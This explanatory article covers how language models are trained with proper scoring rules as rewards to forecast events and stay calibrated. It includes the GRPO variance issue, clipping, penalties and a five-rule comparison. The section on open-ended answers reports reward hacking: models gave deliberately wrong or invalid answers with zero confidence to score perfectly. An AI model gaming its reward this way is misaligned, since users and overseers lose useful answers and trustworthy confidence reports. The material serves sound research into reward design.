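# Does training language models on proper scoring rules keep them calibrated when the world changes?

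## What are proper scoring rules, calibration and regime change?

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The idea developed in weather forecasting in the 1950s, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes applications in economics and psychology by the 1970s. Researchers now use these rules to train language models through reinforcement learning. The model forecasts events that have since resolved, and the score of each forecast becomes its reward. They hope people can then rely on the model's probabilities, so that events it rates at 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time.

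Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a model this way on about 7,000 questions from the news. One of their sample questions asks whether a given month's report will show US consumer prices up at least 4 percent from a year earlier. Suppose a model has learned only from years when prices were stable, and it gets this question just before they start rising quickly.

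Something similar happened to human forecasters in 2021. US inflation, measured as an annualised monthly rate, averaged 6.93 percent that year, while forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, averaged 3.89 percent. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) reconstructed the miss with a small statistical model that predicts each month's inflation from the month before. The model gave a flat forecast of around 3.5 percent when fitted to all the data from 1960 to 2020, but tracked 2021 far more closely when fitted only to the oil-shock years 1973–1980. When crisis months make up a small fraction of the sample, the estimated coefficients stay near their calm-time values, which keeps the forecast near its calm-time level too. Stevanović published this after the event, so hindsight may have helped in picking the 1970s, though the paper also mentions forecasts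 from May 2021 based on the same analogy.

A language model is a very different machine, but it too learns from a record. Would a better grading formula protect it?

### The Brier and log scores

For a yes-or-no question, the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score of a forecast p is (p − y)². Lower is better, and 1 is the worst score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Higher is better, 0 is perfect, and there is no lower limit. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of −0.22. If it does not, the scores are 0.64 and −1.61.

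Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the Brier score will be (1 − p)², and otherwise p², so its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q). The other term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimizes the expected loss only by reporting the true probability, q. Reporting any other p raises the expected loss by exactly (p − q)².

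The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive below q and negative above it, so the maximum is again at p = q. Reporting p instead of q lowers the expected score by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The same algebra works if q is the forecaster's belief, so the scores are incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting is the best strategy. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report beats the honest one in expectation, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. These definitions don't require the belief to be accurate. A forecaster that believes the probability is 5 percent when it is actually 30 percent still expects its best score from reporting 5 percent.

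Some natural-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper. One such rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened. If an event has a 30 percent chance, a forecast of p has an expected score of 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0, so the rule rewards false certainty that the event won't happen. Accuracy, which checks only whether the forecast fell on the right side of one half, is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast below 0.5 does equally well for the same event.

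Reporting the true probability gives the best expected Brier and log scores, but the two scores penalize errors differently. If the true probability is 0.30, reporting 0.05 instead adds an expected penalty of 0.0625 on the Brier score and 0.32 on the log score. Reporting 0.01 raises the Brier penalty by about a third, to 0.084, and more than doubles the log penalty, to 0.78. For numerical outcomes such as next year's inflation rate, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether inflation will be above 1 percent or above 2 percent. A lower CRPS is also better.

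For real events, we can observe the outcome but not q. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds. The researchers ran a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic model up to a chosen point, asked language models what would happen next, and replayed each world about a thousand times with new random seeds. The share of replays in which an event occurs estimates q, so they could compute (p − q)² directly.

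### Calibration and what it leaves out

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over a named set of questions. Of all the questions in the set with a forecast of 40 percent, about 40 percent should turn out yes. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the forecasts into bins by probability (Turtel and colleagues use ten), find the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

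ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) · |oₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ of the N forecasts fall into bin k, pₖ is their average, and oₖ is the fraction of those events that happened.

A forecaster can have a perfect ECE and be of no use to anyone. The reason shows up in a decomposition of the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, and which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a few lines:

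Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of (pₖ − oₖ)². Despite its name, it measures error, so zero is best. Resolution is the weighted average of (oₖ − o)², where o is the frequency of events over the whole set. It grows as the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is o(1 − o) and depends only on the questions. The split is exact when all the forecasts in a bin share one value.

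Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes, and the available evidence sorts the questions into a group of 40, where 24 resolve yes, and a group of 60, where 6 do. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.3 on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Informed | 0.6 on the 40, 0.1 on the 60 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0 |
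| Overconfident | 0.9 on the 40, 0 on the 60 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.192 | 0.18 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The overconfident forecaster has by far the worst ECE but still beats the base-rate forecaster on the Brier score. Under the log score, the overconfident forecaster comes last with an infinite penalty, because six events to which it gave a probability of 0 happened. Its fault is also easier to fix. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always restore reliability but cannot add resolution. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.6 and every 0 as 0.1 turns the overconfident forecaster into the informed one. However, that relabelling relies on past frequencies, so it stops working when those frequencies no longer hold.

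*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a papal election. A forecast that gives each of 100 cardinals a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them becomes pope. A forecast that gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to each of the rest is less well calibrated but plainly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors the second forecast, which scores 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

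Calibration also depends on which questions are scored. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 10 percent on each of 1,000 questions. In quiet conditions, 5 percent of the events happen, and in a crisis, 55 percent do. If 900 of the questions fall in quiet conditions and 100 in a crisis, then 45 + 55 = 100 events happen in total. That is 10 percent of the questions, so the ECE is zero, even though events in the crisis happened 5.5 times as often as forecast.

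### Regime change and a change of questions

A regime change is a change in the process that generates outcomes, so that the same evidence implies different probabilities. Economists have most closely studied location shifts, in which the level that a series tends to return to changes. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, regard location shifts that a model leaves out as the worst source of systematic forecast failure. One of their examples is Britain's Banking Act of 1984, which legalised interest on instant-access deposits. Holding money then cost people less in lost interest, so the same prices and incomes went with a different demand for money.

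Let x be the forecaster's evidence and y the outcome. A regime change alters P(y | x), the probability of the outcome given that evidence. A change in the questions people ask alters P(x) and may leave P(y | x) unchanged, but it still changes scores. Someone who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which, as Paleka and colleagues note, is 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on questions with a 5 percent base rate. Moving a test from rare disasters to close elections would therefore make this forecaster's average score about five times worse, with no loss of skill and no change in the world. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations. In practice the two kinds of change tend to happen together, because people ask different questions in a turbulent year.

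Whether an event counts as a regime change depends on what x contains. Castle and colleagues distinguish the regular forces in an economic model from wider information, such as legislation, wars and new technology, that explains why breaks happen. The Banking Act was a break for an analyst who watched only prices and incomes, but one who had followed the bill could have assigned it a probability, like any other event. A language model given the news could in principle do the same.

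### Structural anchoring

Structural anchoring means keeping a forecast close to what a past base rate, the current state or a trend implies when the chance or the evidence of change warrants a different forecast. A forecaster anchored on the base rate considers only how often similar events happened in the past. One anchored on the current state expects it to continue, for example that a minister will stay in office or a ceasefire will remain unsigned. One anchored on a trend assumes it will continue at its recent rate.

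Simple anchors such as the base rate and the current state make respectable forecasts in ordinary times. Meteorologists call these two climatology and persistence, and use them as benchmarks. For European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, Siegert found a CRPS (lower is better) of 0.22 for climatology, 0.18 for a forecast built from the previous summer's value, and 0.138 for a climate model. Language models do not always beat such benchmarks. In the strategy game of Lee and colleagues, none of 24 models beat a base rate taken from other games on questions with true probabilities between 5 and 95 percent. So a forecast close to an anchor is faulty only if there was a reason to move away from it.

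Anchoring can also produce extreme forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a price series from the Brazilian hyperinflation of 1985–1989. The model wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)" but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were roughly seven million times too high. A median on the trend line is defensible if a break is less likely than not, but the lower quantiles of the forecast should reflect the possibility of currency reform.

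### Missing the break and missing the evidence

A forecaster can give a future break too little probability beforehand, or fail to revise its forecast once evidence of the break is available. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, an example Castle and colleagues use, shows the difference. Nobody had the information to predict the earthquake off Sumatra, but once it had struck, instruments like those already used in the Pacific could have warned the coasts in the wave's path. Castle and colleagues list several conditions for forecasting a break, including that it has prior causes, that relevant information exists, and that the forecaster has this information in time. When these conditions aren't met, a low probability beforehand may be the best anyone can do.

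The 2021 inflation surge shows both failures. In December 2020 the latest inflation figures still came from the old regime, so statistical tests for breaks had nothing to detect, and a model designed to switch between low and high inflation gave the high state a negligible probability. Other signals were available, such as the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure, which stood four standard deviations above its mean. Annualised monthly inflation then reached 6.28 percent in March and 7.46 percent in April, while the professional survey's median forecast for the year rose only from 2.48 percent in February to 3.38 percent in May. Some of that gap is reasonable, since a forecast for a whole year should not follow each month's figure. But according to Stevanović, most forecasters began revising upward only in the second half of the year, when the surge was well under way.

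A forecaster can fail to revise its probability, or it can revise correctly from a bad starting point. Say a break has a 5 percent chance, and news arrives that is eight times as likely if the break is under way as if it is not. The odds move from 1:19 to 8:19, or about 30 percent. A forecaster that stays at 5 percent has failed to revise, which adds about 0.06 to its expected Brier score. Another that started at 0.1 percent and revised by the right factor reaches only 0.8 percent, because its starting probability was too low. A forecaster can also revise in the right direction by the wrong amount. Lee and colleagues told their models a true fact about the later course of the strategy game. Where the fact mattered, the models moved in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, but they misjudged how far to go.

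Models sometimes give unlikely events too much probability. The city simulation included questions whose true probability was 5 percent or less (1.5 percent on average). On these questions, each of the 24 models gave an average forecast between 5 and 30 percent. Part of this overestimate comes from how the questions were selected, since any forecaster with imperfect information will tend to guess too high on questions picked for their low true probability. Even so, eight of the models did no better than the base rate from other cities.

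An unlikely event that happens does not by itself show miscalibration. A forecaster that gave a break a 5 percent chance may have been exactly right even if the break came. Stevanović summarises an argument by Hajdini and Kurmann that people who rationally expect a calm regime to last will repeatedly under-predict inflation once the rare regime arrives. Stevanović adds that their model accounts for the forecast errors of the 1970s but not for those after 2020. Even many misses are only slightly stronger evidence of miscalibration than one if a single break caused them all. For example, a hundred questions might all depend on one tariff decision, each with a true probability of 5 percent and a forecast of 5 percent. One time in twenty they all resolve yes, and the ECE over the set is then 0.95 even though every forecast probability was correct.

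## How is a language model trained on a scoring rule?

To train a model on a scoring rule, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the model does not. A model's training text stops at its training cutoff, so it doesn't cover later events. Researchers gather these events and show the model only news published by some date before each event. Reinforcement learning then makes the responses with better scores more likely.

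### Turning old news into questions

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used only English-language news articles from before a chosen date to generate yes-or-no questions about events due to resolve after it. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later news and recorded whether each event had happened. They dropped any question the model could not settle with high confidence. They trained on 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and horizons from days to several weeks.

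The second model never saw the forecasts, so the trained model could not learn to sway its judgments. The second model's mistakes can still affect calibration. If it missed a tenth of the events that happened, events with a true frequency of 30 percent would appear in the data at 27 percent, and a forecast of 27 percent would get the best expected score.

Another way to make training questions is to start from an article that contains the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had a language model write up to three questions for each of about 248,000 articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another model rejected 60 percent of the 745,000 drafts, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer. It then picked the best question per article and rewrote any wording that revealed the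 answer. About 52,000 questions passed all the filters. Without this rewriting, training made the forecasting model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for wording that revealed the answer.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues took 10,000 ready-made questions from the prediction market Polymarket (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025). They chose a random forecast date between each question's opening and scheduled close, and retrieved headlines from before that date. They trained the model on each question once, in chronological order. On a second pass, the model would already have been rewarded for the right outcome, and they report severe overfitting when they repeated questions.

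The prompt usually includes the evidence. In their comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues asked a model, with its date set to 3 December 2025, whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March, and gave it summaries of ten articles from the preceding two weeks. They told the model to take established facts as true, to weigh experts' predictions as evidence, and to widen its uncertainty if the articles did not help. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave models either news summaries or a tool for reading old revisions of Wikipedia pages.

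Some newer systems also train the model to search for evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model run its own searches in a dated news archive and forecast the same event on several dates. All of these forecasts are scored against the eventual outcome, but each date has its own best probability because the available evidence differs. Ye and colleagues show that the expected shortfall from a perfect forecaster is the sum of two gaps. The first is between the best forecast from the whole archive and the best forecast from what the model found. The second is between the best forecast from what the model found and the forecast it reported. Because the score is a single number, a better score does not show which gap has shrunk.

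### One update, worked through

Given a prompt, the model writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability. Its words are sampled at random, so the same prompt yields different arguments and different forecasts. Researchers sample a group of them: four per question in *Future-as-Label*, eight in the comparison of scoring rules, sixteen in *AlphaBet*. Each response earns a reward, which is the log score or the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

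Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K)/K

Suppose four responses end in 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the event happens.

| Forecast | Brier reward | Brier advantage | Log reward | Log advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.81 | −0.335 | −2.303 | −1.006 |
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.165 | −1.609 | −0.313 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | +0.115 | −0.916 | +0.380 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.385 | −0.357 | +0.940 |

The update makes every word of the responses ending in 0.4 and 0.7 more likely, and every word of the other two less likely, in proportion to the advantages. The score depends only on the final probability, so a careless argument that ends at 0.7 gets as much credit as a careful one that ends there.

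On its own, this update pushes the model toward overconfidence, since the most extreme forecast in the right direction always scores best. Calibration comes from averaging over many questions. If the event had not happened, the Brier advantages would have been +0.165, +0.135, +0.015 and −0.315. If events of this kind happen in 30 percent of the training questions, the average advantages are +0.015, +0.045, +0.045 and −0.105. The forecasts 0.2 and 0.4 tie for the best average because they are the closest to 0.3 and equally far from it.

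The log score's harsher penalties near 0 and 1 carry over to the advantages. Suppose the four forecasts are 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, and the event happens. The highest forecast has a Brier advantage of +0.019 and a log advantage of +0.193, ten times as large. For the 0.7 forecast in the table, the log advantage was only about two and a half times the Brier advantage. A surprising outcome therefore pushes a model much harder under the log score, which also makes training noisier. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic reports that training on about 10,000 questions was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggests that the Brier score's fixed limits keep the updates less variable.

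### Dividing by the standard deviation

The group comparison comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that became popular for training models on mathematics. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates at a similar size across questions, but it undermines the incentive to report honest probabilities.

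The worked example shows how. The four Brier rewards have a standard deviation of 0.274 if the event happens and 0.190 if it does not, so the division shrinks the lesson from a "yes" more than the lesson from a "no". With events happening 30 percent of the time, the average advantages become +0.24, +0.32, +0.18 and −0.74. The forecast 0.4 now does worse than 0.1, although it is closer to the truth. In effect the model is aiming at

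(0.3/0.274) / (0.3/0.274 + 0.7/0.190) ≈ 0.23

instead of 0.30. For the log score the same calculation gives 0.20.

Ye and colleagues prove a general version for large groups and any number of outcomes. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the target unchanged only if the rewards have the same spread under every outcome. Otherwise, the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it, or move probability between outcomes.

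For yes-or-no questions, dividing by the spread of the rewards usually makes the model increasingly overconfident. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) attributes this to what happens during training once most of the model's forecasts are low. The log rewards then vary more after a "yes" than after a "no", so the division weakens the updates from surprising outcomes the most, and those updates would have pulled the forecasts back up. Bereket and Leskovec tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true frequency of "yes", using a minimal model that could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99. Under standard GRPO, the model ended up forecasting 1 percent for every category with a true frequency below one half and 99 percent for every category above it. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. Accuracy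 was 75 percent either way, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. In the Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3 percent of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 7.9 percent when they dropped the division. The standard model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, after writing in its reasoning that the chance was "almost zero". Ye and colleagues ran paired experiments with Brier and log rewards and found that the division worsened both scores under either reward, mainly through poorer reliability. Accuracy stayed about the same.

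Researchers training forecasters now generally leave the division out. Dr. GRPO, a published variant, omits it and also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length, which had favored long answers. ReMax, as Turtel and colleagues describe it in the Polymarket paper, replaces the group average with a baseline that a separately trained component predicts.

| Algorithm | Advantage | Effect on the honest target |
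|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (reward − group average) / group standard deviation | Usually moves it |
| Dr. GRPO | reward − group average | Keeps it |
| ReMax | reward − learned baseline | Keeps it, if the baseline ignores the sampled forecast |

Subtracting a baseline is harmless because it shifts the rewards of all possible responses by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. The group average is a slight exception because it includes the response's own reward. With groups of K responses, this multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/K, which shrinks it by a quarter for groups of four but doesn't change its direction.

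### Penalties, clipping and fines

Many training runs include a penalty for drifting from the original model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It helps preserve the model's language, but it also rewards keeping the original forecasts. Suppose the original model forecasts 0.05 in 99 of 100 samples and 0.30 in the other, and the correct probability is 0.30. Forecasting 0.30 instead of 0.05 improves the expected Brier score by 0.0625. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of forecasting 0.30 by exp(0.0625/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.9, so the trained model would still forecast 0.30 less than 2 percent of the time. At β = 0.005 the factor is about 270,000, so the penalty has little effect.

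The Polymarket experiments started with a weight of 0.005 on the penalty for drift. The researchers measured drift from a recent copy of the model, which they kept updating, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far. For the comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues removed the penalty, arguing that it reduces forecast quality to keep the model close to the old one.

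Clipping is a smaller distortion. No training run can use the log score's infinite penalties, so in both of their 2026 papers Turtel and colleagues move every forecast into the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring it. The worst possible log score is then about −6.9. Forecasts of 0 and 0.001 get the same score, so the model isn't rewarded for distinguishing a chance of 1 in 2,000 from a chance of 1 in a million. If the true chance is 1 in 100, forecasting 0 instead of 0.01 lowers the expected score by 0.014, whereas without clipping it would lower it by an infinite amount.

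Ye and colleagues clip the log score by putting a floor of 0.001 under the probability given to the actual outcome, with no matching ceiling, and show that the clipped score is no longer proper. For an event with a 1 in 2,000 chance, a forecast of 0 has a slightly better expected score than a forecast of the true probability, because it receives full marks when the event doesn't happen and only the capped penalty when it does. The Brier score doesn't need clipping.

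Responses without a readable probability also need a reward. The Polymarket experiments gave them −1, the worst possible Brier reward. With a milder penalty, an unreadable response could score better than a forecast. For example, if the penalty were −0.25, the reward for a forecast of 50 percent, a model that forecasts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6 would do better by writing nonsense, because its expected reward is −0.33.

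A large penalty for an unreadable response lowers the group's average, which raises the advantages of the other responses. For the log score, Turtel and colleagues set the penalty at −8, just below the worst valid score. If the response ending in 0.7 in the worked example had been unreadable, the group's average would have dropped to −3.21, and the forecast of 0.1 would have had an advantage of +0.90 even though the event happened. Under the Brier score with a penalty of −1, that forecast's advantage would still have been negative, at −0.11. These effects add noise without bias, and at most 0.27 percent of responses in that study were unreadable.

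Ye and colleagues prove that penalties for bad formatting leave the best policy unchanged as long as some optimal forecaster can pass all the format checks. There is no such guarantee for rewards for style. After some models began mixing Chinese into English sentences or producing gibberish, the Polymarket researchers deducted points for both, and their scheme could also add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. If confident forecasts are easier to explain well, this bonus rewards the model for reporting more confidence than it has.

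### When the model also chooses the answer

On a yes-or-no question, the model chooses only a probability, but on an open-ended question such as "Who will be the next prime minister?" it also chooses the answer. If it is rewarded only for its calibration score, it can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and score perfectly.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw exactly this when they trained a question-answering model on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, with empty or trivial answers and a calibration error of zero. Their remedy, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a point for being right. With c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a stated confidence of q, the reward is

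R = c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The first term doesn't depend on q, so the best confidence is still q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct.

With the log score in place of the Brier score, honesty still pays, but accuracy may not. The expected reward for an honest confidence becomes

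p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If the model reports its true chance p of being right, the slope of its expected reward is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. In that range, an answer less likely to be right can score higher. An answer with a 20 percent chance of being right scores −0.30 on average, while one with a 5 percent chance scores −0.15. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores exactly 0, which is better than an honest best guess scores on average unless the guess has at least about a 65 percent chance of being right.

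Damani and colleagues used a small task to test whether a model would discover this. The model saw at most five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the log version, the model gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. With the Brier version, it kept guessing and was right 34.4 percent of the time.

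On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, the log version did not collapse, though it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5 percent against 62.1). The risk from the loophole therefore depends on the task, and it is greatest where the best available guess is usually wrong, as it often is in open-ended forecasting. A larger reward for correctness would not close the loophole for the pure log score, because its penalties have no limit. Clipping at 0.001 limits the penalties, and a correctness reward of about 7 points would then be enough to close it.

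Even the Brier version gives a model little reward for improving on hard questions, because p² is nearly flat close to zero. Raising an answer's chance of being correct from 1 to 5 percent adds only 0.0024 to the expected reward. Chandak and colleagues found that training on this kind of reward alone hurt exploration on hard questions, while rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, so they combined the two. If a correct answer earns one more point, the same improvement adds 0.0424.

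### Copying targets and ranking answers

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler method that trains the model to reproduce target text. It can also give the model an incentive to report honest probabilities. If the target is the single word "yes" or "no", the standard training loss is the log score of the probability the model gave to that word. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building classifiers for legal documents, shows how reinforcement learning can train on the Brier score. The model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, and one option is sampled. The reward is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it is not, minus the probability the model gave it. The average update is half the update from optimizing the Brier score directly. When outcomes are known, training directly on the Brier score reaches the same optimum without the sampling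 noise.

Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the model reasons in words before it forecasts. Nobody has an ideal example of how to reason about, say, a ceasefire in December 2025, so the model has no text to copy. Training can instead sample several arguments from the model and compare the scores of the resulting forecasts.

An intermediate approach uses the outcomes to decide which arguments the model learns to copy. According to Chandak and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues did this in 2024 by fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning when the resulting forecast had a better Brier score than the prediction market. On its own, a filter like this ignores how much better or worse the forecast was. If the market price were 0.3 and the event happened 30 percent of the time, the filter would keep the response ending in 0.7, one of the four forecasts from before, in 30 percent of cases.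 It would discard that response in the other 70 percent, but the large penalties in those cases would not count against the response.

Training on ranked forecasts has a similar flaw. In early 2025, before moving to scoring-rule rewards, researchers tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They preferred the response whose probability was closer to the outcome. If the true chance is 30 percent and the two forecasts are 0.3 and 0.1, then 0.1 is closer the seven times in ten that the event doesn't happen, so most pairs train the model to favor 0.1. But 0.3 has the better expected Brier score, 0.21 against 0.25, because the score also reflects how far 0.1 misses in the other three cases. Standard GRPO with groups of two has the same defect, since dividing by the standard deviation turns every pair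 of advantages into +1 and −1. In the Polymarket experiments later that year, Turtel and colleagues kept DPO only as a baseline.

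## Does the training improve calibration on ordinary held-out questions?

In most published experiments, models trained on a scoring rule become better calibrated on questions they have not seen, and the best runs cut the calibration error by more than half. In the most closely controlled experiment, from August 2026, Turtel and colleagues trained the same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, under five different scoring rules.

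### One model, five scoring rules

Every run drew from the same 7,076 training questions and took 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight forecasts per question. Each trained model then answered 965 held-out test questions five times each, and the results below average all the answers. The event asked about happened for 27.0 percent of the training questions and 28.5 percent of the test questions.

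Besides the log and Brier scores, the researchers tried three other strictly proper rules. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), belong to the beta family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalized most. Beta(1,1) weights the whole scale equally and is equivalent to the Brier score. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight on probabilities near one half.

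| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average length of response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can improve its AUC or its calibration without improving the other.

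Forecasting the base rate of 28.5 percent on every test question would give a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018 and the log- and Brier-trained models beat it by 0.039, so training slightly more than doubled the model's advantage. Resampling the test questions gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.012 to 0.030 for the log reward's improvement over the untrained model. The interval for the Brier reward is almost the same, and the interval for Beta(8,8) is 0.001 to 0.026.

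Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an ECE of about 0.03 on 965 questions in ten bins, because chance alone can easily move the observed frequency in a bin of a hundred questions three or four percentage points from its true value. The log-trained model's ECE of 0.043 is not far above that.

Beta(8,8) did much worse on calibration, although honest forecasts earn the best expected score under it too. This is probably because it gives errors near a probability of 0.1 less than a thousandth of the weight it gives errors near 0.5. A model can forecast 5 percent where 15 percent is right and lose almost nothing, and many forecasts should be that low because fewer than three in ten events in the set happen. Strictly proper rules differ in how heavily they penalize the same error, and 200 steps of training may not be enough to correct errors when the penalty is small.

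The experiment also covers only one base model, one set of news questions and one set of training settings, which the researchers did not tune for each rule. Most results come from a single run. Response lengths differed more than sevenfold, so the runs used unequal amounts of computation. Length doesn't explain the calibration results, though, because the log-trained model wrote less than the untrained one. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training, and they built the questions with its proprietary software.

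### Bias, noise and information

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. If one forecaster's probabilities are all 0.1 above the best probability that the evidence supports, the expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than it would be without the error. If a second forecaster's probabilities are 0.1 too high for a random half of the events and 0.1 too low for the rest, the expected score is also 0.01 worse. The first forecaster has a bias, which subtracting 0.1 would correct. The second has noise, which averaging several independent forecasts of the same event would reduce. A third forecaster might have neither fault but lack the evidence to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which adjusting the forecasts would not fix.

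Turtel and colleagues separated these sources of error with a method that one of them, Ville Satopää, published with others in 2021. It assumes that an event happens when a hidden, normally distributed quantity passes a threshold, and that each forecast reflects a partial and distorted reading of that quantity. Bias is a constant shift in the reading, information is how closely the reading follows the hidden quantity, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. The table gives each part's estimated contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means training made that part worse.

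| Reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

About 60 percent of the gain from either the log or the Brier reward comes from reduced bias. The trained models gave far more low probabilities than the untrained one, which suggests that the untrained model's forecasts were generally too high and that training taught it how rarely questions of this kind resolve yes. The lower forecasts also suited the test set because its share of yes outcomes was almost the same as in training. If many more such events happened, the same downward shift would be a mistake.

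The rest of the gain differs between the log- and Brier-trained models. The log reward mainly made forecasts less noisy, while the Brier reward did more to separate events that happened from those that didn't. The researchers suggest that low noise matters more to someone acting on a single forecast, and that separating events matters more to someone ranking them. They add that someone who averages many forecasts can tolerate noise as long as the bias is low.

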